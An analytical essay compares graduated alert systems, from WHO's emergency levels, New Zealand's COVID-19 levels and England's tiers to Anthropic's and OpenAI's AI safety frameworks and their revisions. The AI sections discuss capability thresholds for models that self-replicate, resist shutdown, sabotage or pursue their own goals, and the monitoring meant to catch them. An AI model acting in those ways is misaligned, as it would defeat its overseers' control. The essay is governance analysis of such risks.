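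WHO could either declare an emergency or not, with no level in between. Its committee was divided when it first met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020, so WHO declared nothing. It declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 known cases outside China, but many governments still did little. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, later described February 2020 as a lost month. Some countries reacted only after 11 March, when the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the regulations.

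Several experts therefore wanted more levels. *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) describes a proposal for three. The lowest would cover a high-risk outbreak in one country, the middle level would cover limited spread in several countries, and the highest would cover large clusters in several countries with continuing local transmission. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, wanted a longer sequence of levels. *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?* (Ravelo, 2024) reports his argument that gradual alerts would allow earlier action and spare WHO from accusations of raising false alarms.

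According to Third World Network, the US proposed that WHO should be able to issue intermediate alerts and declare regional emergencies, and South Korea, New Zealand, Russia and India made similar suggestions. A committee that reviewed the regulations after COVID-19 accepted that an intermediate alert could help countries prepare in proportion to the risk, and might make them more willing to share information because they would fear travel bans less. But Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* reports that the committee also warned that another level would do nothing about countries that ignored the existing rules.

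That objection is strong. Many governments did not act on the emergency WHO declared in January 2020, even though it was the highest alert WHO had, and a lower one would probably have prompted less action. An intermediate alert might still have helped if it had come a week or two earlier and released money or staff automatically.

In April 2024 the negotiators' draft included an "early action alert" for events short of an emergency. Drug manufacturers complained that the term was vague, according to Health Policy Watch's *Praise and criticism as talks to amend international health rules near conclusion*. Governments dropped the alert from the text they adopted on 1 June. They kept a new top level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The disease must have spread widely or be at high risk of doing so, threaten to overwhelm health systems, threaten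 substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid action across whole governments and societies.

So the debate about earlier warning ended with an alert level for situations that are already very bad. Gostin said during the talks that once WHO determines a pandemic emergency, "it's really almost too late to do anything about it". Berman and Sharma conclude that most of the mechanisms in the amendments are soft, consultative or voluntary, and that countries could agree on them because nobody would enforce them strictly.

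The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except for the United States and a few other countries that had formally rejected them, according to South Centre (2025). A separate Pandemic Agreement would attach supply commitments to the new level. Under its planned supply system, participating manufacturers would offer WHO a fifth of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. But the agreement binds only countries that ratify it, and it can't take effect until 60 have done so.

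### Ebola and the new top level

WHO soon had to decide whether to use the new level. On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but determined that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. He was the first director-general to declare an emergency before convening the expert committee. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he reported 51 confirmed cases in Congo and two in Uganda, with almost 600 more suspected. The committee agreed with him two days later. It met again in August, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records the same decision on both points.

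By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO kept the international emergency in place but appears never to have declared a pandemic emergency for Ebola or any other disease.

Confirmed cases in Congo had therefore risen more than two-hundredfold while the alert level stayed the same. Some of that increase reflects better testing, since WHO knew in May that the true number of cases was much larger than the confirmed count. WHO can also revise its recommendations without changing the level, and did so. But a health minister or donor could not tell from the level alone how the situation had changed between May and November. The declaration also did not oblige anyone to pay health workers, and Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reported that some had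 not been paid since August and had gone on strike.

WHO's ratings still depend heavily on how widely a disease has spread. In 2009 WHO gave its highest rating to a virus that caused only mild illness in most patients. In 2026 it gave its second-highest rating to Ebola, which had killed almost half of the people confirmed to have it but had spread much less widely. Both decisions are defensible because WHO uses its alerts to coordinate countries, but this means the levels don't rank diseases by how dangerous they are.

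A level with no proportionate response attached can lead to too much action or too little. In 2009 some governments had chosen to respond with huge vaccine orders, which they couldn't easily reduce. In early 2020 many governments had no response planned and waited. When an AI company announces that its model has reached a certain level, outsiders are in a similar position unless the announcement commits the company to something they can look up.

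### New Zealand's four levels

Some national scales did set out the response. Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, introduced four alert levels on 21 March 2020. The government adjusted the details over time, but the main measures were as follows.

| Level | Official view of the risk | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The country has contained the disease | Border controls, testing and contact tracing |
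| 2 | Contained, but community spread remains a risk | Businesses open with distancing; gatherings usually limited to 100 |
| 3 | Possibly not contained | People stay within their household group; shops serve customers without contact; weddings and funerals limited to 10 |
| 4 | Probably not contained | People stay at home except for essential trips; only essential businesses open; schools close |

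New Zealand's alert levels clearly specified the responses, so a café owner could look up whether she could open at each level. The triggers were looser, because ministers chose the level by judging the evidence, without a fixed number of cases to go by. The government also made the top level easier to bear by paying employers a subsidy of NZ$585.80 a week for each full-time worker.

New Zealand passed quickly through the lower alert levels as restrictions tightened. Ardern announced the system at Level 2, moved to Level 3 two days later, when there were 102 cases, and imposed Level 4 two days after that. The lower levels mattered more when restrictions eased. The country spent almost five weeks at Level 4, about two at Level 3 and almost four at Level 2, before returning to Level 1 in June with no known active cases. When an outbreak in Auckland followed in August, ministers could put the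 city at Level 3 and the rest of the country at Level 2, and people already knew what those levels meant.

*COVID-19 in New Zealand and the impact of the national response* (Jefferies et al., 2020) examined all 1,503 cases up to mid-May. New infections peaked at 8.5 per million people per day while the government was raising the alert levels, then fell to 3.2 early in the lockdown and kept falling. The study is descriptive, so it cannot separate the effect of the alert levels from that of the border closure. The border closed to most travellers in the same week, and more than two-thirds of the cases had come from abroad or were linked to someone who had. *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control* (Binny et al., 2021) used a simulation to try to separate the two measures. Changing the date of Level 4 made much more difference than changing the date of the border measures,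 and a later lockdown produced considerably worse results.

New Zealand did well partly because it moved through its alert scale in four days, which suggests that mild early steps are not always enough. However, the government announced the measures before it had secured the legal power to impose them. The High Court later ruled that the order to stay at home had been justified but was unlawful for its first nine days.

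### England's tiers

England introduced three local tiers on 14 October 2020. In Tier 1, people could meet in groups of up to six, and pubs closed at 10 p.m. In Tier 2, people could not meet other households indoors. Tier 3 extended that ban to private gardens and many outdoor venues, and closed pubs that didn't serve meals. Ministers assigned each area to a tier without a published numerical trigger.

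Ministers also bargained with local leaders over Tier 3, the top tier. Greater Manchester's mayor, Andy Burnham, wanted £65 million to support businesses and workers, and the government offered £60 million. The talks went on for about ten days while infections rose. When they collapsed, ministers imposed Tier 3 anyway. The measures were in writing, but nobody had settled beforehand who would pay for them. Agreeing a sum for each tier in September could have prevented the ten-day delay.

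Laydon and colleagues (2021) estimated the tiers' effects in *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission in the UK between the first and second national lockdowns*. They estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, for 310 local areas and separated national trends from local differences between the tiers. Tier 1 had a negligible effect, Tier 2 reduced transmission by 6 percent, and Tier 3 reduced it by 23 percent.

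In *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths and hospital admissions in England*, Davies and colleagues (2021) instead measured how the tiers changed people's movements and social contacts, then fed those changes into a model of the epidemic. They estimated effects of only about 2 percent for Tier 2 and 10 percent for Tier 3.

Laydon and colleagues put the average reproduction number at 1.3 for the period just before the tiers began. The table applies each estimate to that figure and follows 1,000 infections through five rounds of transmission, which would take roughly a month.

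| Measures | Reproduction number | New infections in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, as in Tier 1 | 1.30 | 3,700 |
| Tier 2, Davies estimate | 1.27 | 3,400 |
| Tier 2, Laydon estimate | 1.22 | 2,700 |
| Tier 3, Davies estimate | 1.17 | 2,200 |
| Tier 3, Laydon estimate | 1.00 | 1,000 |

On either estimate, the epidemic would still have been growing in an average area in Tier 1 or 2. Laydon and colleagues calculated that 93 percent of the areas would have begun to suppress their epidemics if all of them had been in Tier 3 by the November lockdown, compared with the 29 percent that actually did.

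The estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and both have limitations. The October tiers lasted just over three weeks, which included a school holiday in most of the country. Few areas entered Tier 3, and those that did already had high infection rates, so their residents may have become more careful regardless of the rules. Most of these areas had also been under earlier local restrictions. People also travelled between tiers, which makes neighbouring areas harder to compare. The studies do agree on which tiers had larger effects, and that the effect of Tier 2 was very small.

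The lower tiers were detailed and tolerable to the public, but they failed to stop the epidemic. All of England went into lockdown on 5 November. In its November 2025 report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November lockdown shorter, milder or perhaps unnecessary. This judgment, too, covers only one country in one autumn, and it depends on models of a lockdown that never happened.

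The government brought back tougher tiers on 2 December and put about 99 percent of the population in the upper two. Alpha, a new variant that was roughly 50 percent more transmissible, was already spreading in the south-east. It would have raised an area's reproduction number from 1.3 to almost 2, and a 23 percent reduction would then have lowered it to about 1.5. On 19 December ministers announced a fourth tier with a stay-at-home order, which took effect the next morning in London and much of the south-east. By 6 January all of England was back in lockdown.

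## Reading the documents: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic revised its AI Safety Levels eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and mostly loosened them for the most dangerous models. England's government, by contrast, tightened its COVID-19 tiers twice in under ten weeks as infections kept rising despite them. Anthropic wrote one demanding level, ASL-3, and has kept most of it. It never finished writing the higher levels, and in February 2026 it turned much of what it had promised for them into advice to the whole industry.

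### Four levels and a promise

Anthropic (2023) focused its original policy on catastrophes that an AI model would directly cause, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving weapons information that a search engine can't find, but too unreliably to be useful | Tests for ASL-3 abilities; security against opportunistic attackers; usage rules; training to refuse harmful requests |
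| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that states can beat only at significant expense; automated detection of misuse; attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, which must fail |
| ASL-4 | Undefined; one guess was a model that had become the main source of risk in a field such as cyberattacks | Undefined; guesses included secure rooms of the kind intelligence agencies use, and outside audits |

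Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. Some of the ASL-3 safeguards were specific enough for an outsider to check. For instance, the company would keep records of prompts and responses for at least 30 days. It expected its ASL-3 commitments to become "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two.

Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and offered only guesses about it. It had promised to define each level one step ahead, so it had to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It already suspected that adequate security for ASL-4 would take several years of planning.

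These commitments depended on the promise to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called that promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. This was an unusually direct attempt to make a drastic response affordable. But Anthropic did not specify a sum or a length of time, so outsiders could not tell whether it had set aside enough money.

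In a footnote, Anthropic said that the danger of other companies' models would not justify lowering the safety level of its own. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments.

### What would follow a worrying test

The 2023 trigger for autonomy was almost as concrete as a capital ratio. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a simple program that spreads itself to undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it met the trigger if it passed at least half the tasks. The company expected to replace the tasks with better ones.

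Anthropic also wanted its triggers to go off early. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvement in technique. It aimed to set each trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just short of the trigger at one test could then reach at most four times the trigger level by the next, still a factor of 1.5 below the danger.

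If a model met a trigger and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would put that security in place and continue training. If the security wasn't ready, it would pause training and check whether the model was really close to the next level. After a false alarm, it could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level and put its security in place. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock away its weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

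The response was milder if a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and, in an emergency, add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing ones.

This is more graduated than the promise to pause suggests on its own. Still, if safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to halt training before doing the analysis, whereas a bank in the same position would stay open while it wrote its repair plan.

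### From lists of controls to required outcomes

When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it listed several ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed its autonomy tasks without updating the policy, and used tests in one field that weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

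Version 2.0 therefore lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It also applied the levels to safeguards instead of models, so one model could need ASL-3 security without needing ASL-3 protection against misuse by its users. This lets the company move in smaller steps, strengthening one kind of protection at a time.

Anthropic's new text turned the autonomy trigger into a checkpoint. If a model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour programming tasks, the company would do more testing, but it no longer had to impose ASL-3 automatically. By then, it aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard or come close. Anthropic explained that it now considered these abilities too mild to need ASL-3. It may have learned more about the risk, or it may have moved a threshold that its models were approaching; it isn't clear from the text which. Still,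 a checkpoint is a good early step, because extra tests and early preparation are far less disruptive than a pause.

Anthropic also replaced many of its detailed ASL-3 controls with results that the safeguards had to achieve, such as withstanding persistent attempts at misuse. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether the safeguards met the standard. Outsiders would now have to judge an argument that the safeguards were adequate, where before they could have checked a list of controls. Anthropic did keep a few numbers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security and related work.

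One change made the rule stricter by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so an inconclusive test would lead to ASL-3 safeguards. The case for early triggers in banking is similar, in that a false alarm is tolerable if the response is mild, but this reasoning works less well when the response is a halt.

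### The next level loses its deadline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect in March of that year, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. The split made the rule for research more gradual. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, while AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security.

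In the same update, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level one step ahead. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That is true of the abilities, because a model may be excellent at programming and mediocre at biology. But the old promise had also set a deadline for writing down the next response. The company kept only a later deadline, to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. A developer could meet that deadline by describing the safeguards the day before it needed them, when it would be too late to build them.

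Anthropic still left most of ASL-4 undefined and planned to add the details later. It said ASL-4 would protect against theft by states, and it expected the new weapons threshold to require ASL-4. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, committing only to keep assessing the risk and to consider measures such as restricted access.

### Insiders leave the standard

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model. It narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded every insider whom a state had compromised, along with "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The standard still required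 protection against other insiders, criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. State programmes that specifically target Anthropic were already excluded, although in 2023 the company had wanted theft to cost even states a significant amount.

Anthropic argued that the danger from an ASL-3 model came mainly from large numbers of people using it without filters, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the filters than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so leaving those employees out made little difference to the risk. The first argument is plausible. But an employee who published a stolen copy would also give large numbers of people an unfiltered model, and the company could not undo that the way it can fix a faulty filter.

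The company kept basic controls on insiders and said it would strengthen them in preparation for higher levels. But it had made the required response less demanding just as it came due, whereas a bank can't redefine capital when its ratio reaches 8 percent.

### Emergency steps for a model that outruns its safeguards

Version 2.2 also contains the closest thing to a graduated emergency plan in any version of the policy. It covers the case where a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet put in place.

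If a chatbot already in use turned out to cross the weapons threshold, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, such as blocking its answers on dangerous biology or passing those questions to a weaker model. Someone using the chatbot to write invoices wouldn't notice a change. If these measures weren't enough, Anthropic would replace the model with one below the threshold until the full safeguards were ready.

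For security, the company could first move the weights to an isolated network that met the ASL-3 standard. If no interim measure was adequate, it would delete them. Meanwhile, it would monitor any new model in training and pause training if that model became as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security. Training could resume once that security was in place, even if the protections against misuse were unfinished.

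In a footnote, Anthropic added a step short of a pause. If a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow further training, limited to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute, until the ASL-3 measures were ready. Like a sloped harvest control rule, this step would slow the activity before stopping it, but the officer did not have to use it.

These steps share several virtues of the bank rule. They are mostly in writing, and the mild ones come first. Interim measures could be quicker or simpler than the full standard, but they had to give the same assurance. However, the plan set no dates. Anthropic promised to act "promptly", whereas a bank regulator has 90 days to close a critically undercapitalized bank or justify doing something else. The plan was also written around ASL-3, the level Anthropic had nearly finished preparing for, and had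 nothing comparable for a model that needed ASL-4.

Another footnote weakened the whole commitment by allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

### Company plans and advice to the industry

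Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every leading developer should do. The table below summarises both columns of the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
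| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
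| Having the access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Research into much stronger security; central records of all critical development work; tests of model behaviour; outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, insiders with full access and the models themselves |

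RAND, a US research organisation, grades security by the most capable thief it could stop. Its level 4 is roughly what Anthropic had meant by ASL-4 security.

The two columns nearly agree in the top row, because Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation, but they differ more in the lower rows. For automated research, the recommended safeguards would restrain even a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers, the kind of insiders the 2025 revision had excluded from the scope of ASL-3. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans a set of projects and reports, and it does not guarantee how safe such advanced AI would be.

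Anthropic stopped listing controls for future levels because it found such lists "overly rigid". It says developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. The company concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate, though none has that power over Anthropic. It now uses the names ASL-2 and ASL-3 only for safeguards that protect existing models.

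Two kinds of document have taken over some functions of the AI Safety Levels. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of them, including the launch of its security research projects. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it has decided to proceed. If that decision relies heavily on the fact that rivals pose risks anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees aspects of the company's governance.

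It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a report's conclusion should have stopped a release than whether the report appeared on time, because Anthropic has no fixed level of risk at which it must stop. In 2013, WHO similarly separated its pandemic phases from national measures, although Anthropic still ties some responses to its thresholds.

### A trigger that kept moving

The threshold for automated research matters most, because Anthropic's remaining promises of delay depend on it. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so the company clarified in April that it meant doubling the pace of progress.

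In the July text, Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so the combined gain is ninefold. Two years of such progress in a single year would be an 81-fold gain. Progress that fast, or a firm expectation of it, meets the threshold if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. A model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

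The July revision settled a harder case, in which AI tools do much of the research but other sources of progress decline, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed on those grounds, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. This is defensible, but it means that AI could take over much of the company's research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

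Beside this threshold, in both the February and July texts, Anthropic says that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding responses may be sensible. This is the argument for a graduated rule. Oddly, version 3.0 removed a threshold of this kind, AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher, which came earlier and required a milder response. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but warned that it was getting harder to be confident about this. It had started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage anyway, as a precaution. A new early threshold could make such reports a requirement.

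### When Anthropic would still delay

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

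Now suppose that a rival is three months behind and has poor safeguards. Anthropic isn't far enough ahead for the first promise to apply, and the rival's safeguards are too weak for the second, so Anthropic has promised no delay. This is arguably the most dangerous of the three cases, and the one in which halting alone would hurt the company most. A model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate research wouldn't trigger either promise, whatever rivals were doing.

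Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it has made clear since April that it remains free to do so, as any company is. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if this would cost no more than it cost the competitor, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### The versions against the three tests

| Version | Is the response specified? | Is it affordable? | Biggest jump |
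|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | ASL-3 largely; ASL-4 no | ASL-3 yes, with effort; a pause only with enough money set aside | From normal training to a pause of unknown length |
| 2.0, October 2024 | ASL-3 by outcome, so harder to check; ASL-4 no | ASL-3 yes; a long pause doubtful | Still a pause, but with temporary measures for ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | As before, without the promise to define the next level a step ahead | As before | As before, with an extra step for AI research |
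| 2.2, May 2025 | As before, with most dangerous insiders excluded | ASL-3 slightly easier | As before |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Existing safeguards partly; above them, mostly goals and reports | Yes, by design | Small in most cases; a delay of unknown length in two competitive situations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As before, with a more detailed trigger for automated research | Yes | As before |

These are rough judgments. The last two rows look best on affordability and jumps largely because Anthropic removed the most demanding step. If a rule cuts permitted activity from 97 percent to zero at its last level, deleting that level removes the jump without making anybody safer. Adding levels at, say, 80, 60 and 30 percent would have made the rule more gradual.

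### Why Anthropic changed course

When Anthropic announced version 3, it claimed some successes for the old policy. It said that having to meet ASL-3 had pushed its engineers to build better filters against weapons requests, and that it had met the whole standard alone at "reasonable costs". It did not expect to be able to meet the higher levels the same way.

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic couldn't reliably measure how dangerous its models were. They now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company could apply ASL-3 as a precaution, but it had only a weak case for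 asking governments and rivals to do the same. It had hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clear, but in the United States they mostly hadn't.

It also doubted that one company could meet the higher standards, citing RAND's judgment that level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". The example is weaker than it seems because the minimum in version 2.2 was closer to level 4. However, Anthropic had expected that a dramatic acceleration of AI research might require stronger security than that minimum.

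The central argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others press on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. Whether a pause raises or lowers the overall risk depends on how rivals and governments respond. In a hypothetical example, three companies do equal amounts of AI work. The careful one adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the other two add 2 points each, for a total of 5. If the careful company stops and its rivals split its work between them, each rival adds 3 points and the total rises to 6. If the rivals don't expand, the total falls to 4. If the pause alarms a government into imposing the careful company's safeguards on both rivals, the total falls to 3, even if they take over all the work.

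So a lone pause can make matters worse, but not necessarily. Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It rewrote its promise before declaring that any trigger for the higher safeguards had been met, so this was not forbearance in the strict sense. It looks more like the government in the flood plain example announcing, while some plots are still empty, that it will build the levees after all.

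Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, and that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. That is a fair argument against weakening a level while keeping its name, but it doesn't rule out adding levels between ASL-3 and the standards Anthropic couldn't meet alone.

### Retreat or candour

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, though the views are their own. They report that some people complained that Anthropic had let its pause commitment look more binding than it was, while others maintain that it was stronger than the company now suggests. Both groups see the change as a reason to trust Anthropic's next promises less.

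The 2023 text gives the second group considerable support. It states the commitment to pause outright, provides for financing it, and rules out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. Version 2 weakens their case because its footnote on competitors made the commitment conditional. The first group can reply that a company that leads with a promise shouldn't put the main exception in a footnote.

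Williams and Freund's own first reaction was negative. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to solve the collective problem. In their view, Anthropic won't achieve the same effect by reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying the model's release. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. One of the company's roadmap goals was to propose a "regulatory ladder", a set of public rules that tighten as risk grows.

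They became more favourable after a closer reading. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or use a footnote to avoid. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a halt. Existing protections stayed in place, and the Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any customer has access to them. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on the new version and defends it on similar grounds.

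The argument from honesty is persuasive against keeping the 2023 promise unchanged, but it is a weaker defence of replacing it with so little. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Either would be cheap, and an outsider with access to the company's records could check compliance. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

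## Reading the documents: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other tiered frameworks

OpenAI still promises to halt development if one of its models reaches the top threshold in its framework, the kind of promise that Anthropic largely dropped in February 2026. Google DeepMind makes no such promise in its current framework, but it has added milder steps below its main thresholds, which OpenAI has not done.

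### Four levels, two consequences

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sorted risk into low, medium, high and critical levels in four fields: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction, and "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to do AI research or survive on its own. OpenAI planned to score each model twice, first in the most dangerous form its testers could produce and then with safeguards in place.

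The second score determined what OpenAI could do with a model. The company could release it only if the score was medium or below, and develop it further only if the score was high or below. If a model scored critical in cybersecurity without safeguards, OpenAI would have to stop making it more capable until safeguards brought the score down to high, and could not release it until the score came down to medium. OpenAI could continue working to make the model safer throughout.

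OpenAI attached the same rules to low and medium, so the rules changed only twice across the four levels. A medium rating would have been a good point to require a modest early response, such as more frequent tests. When OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, it removed the low and medium levels, explaining that they had played no part in how it applied the policy.

The new version also changed which abilities would lead to a halt. In 2023, a model that could get its own weights out of OpenAI's systems would have counted as critical. The closest entry in 2025 is the ability to survive and replicate while resisting shutdown. OpenAI lists this only as a subject for research, and its planned response is to move the ability into the group that has thresholds. OpenAI also removed the thresholds for persuasion and lowered the threshold for the top level in cybersecurity. The 2023 wording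 described a model that could exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", whereas the 2025 wording requires this only in many well-defended critical systems.

OpenAI's testing routine became looser too. In 2023 the company planned to test a model whenever its effective compute more than doubled, and to hold a safety drill at least once a year. In 2025 it tied most testing to planned releases and to powerful systems for internal use. It also gave drills a lower priority, preferring to keep trying to break its own safeguards. But a company that might have to stop an expensive training run at short notice has good reason to practise doing so.

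OpenAI made a clear improvement when it stopped judging safeguards by repeating the ability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses test questions can get a low score even if a determined attacker could get round the refusals. Staff now write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work.

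### High and Critical since 2025

The current framework covers three fields, each with two thresholds.

| Field | High threshold | Response at High | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
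| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model acting on its own before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

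At the Critical level, OpenAI's main response is the same in every field. The company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The security controls at High are the most specific responses in the document. Employees must use multi-factor authentication and company-managed devices. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure, staff must be on call day and night, and outside auditors must check the controls. An auditor could verify most of this, although OpenAI often says "regularly" where a bank rule would give a number of days.

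The safeguards against misuse are looser. OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the text sets no level of assurance and therefore "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right. OpenAI could have required, for example, that hired experts fail to extract dangerous help in 500 hours of trying. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but an outsider could check whether the safeguards met it.

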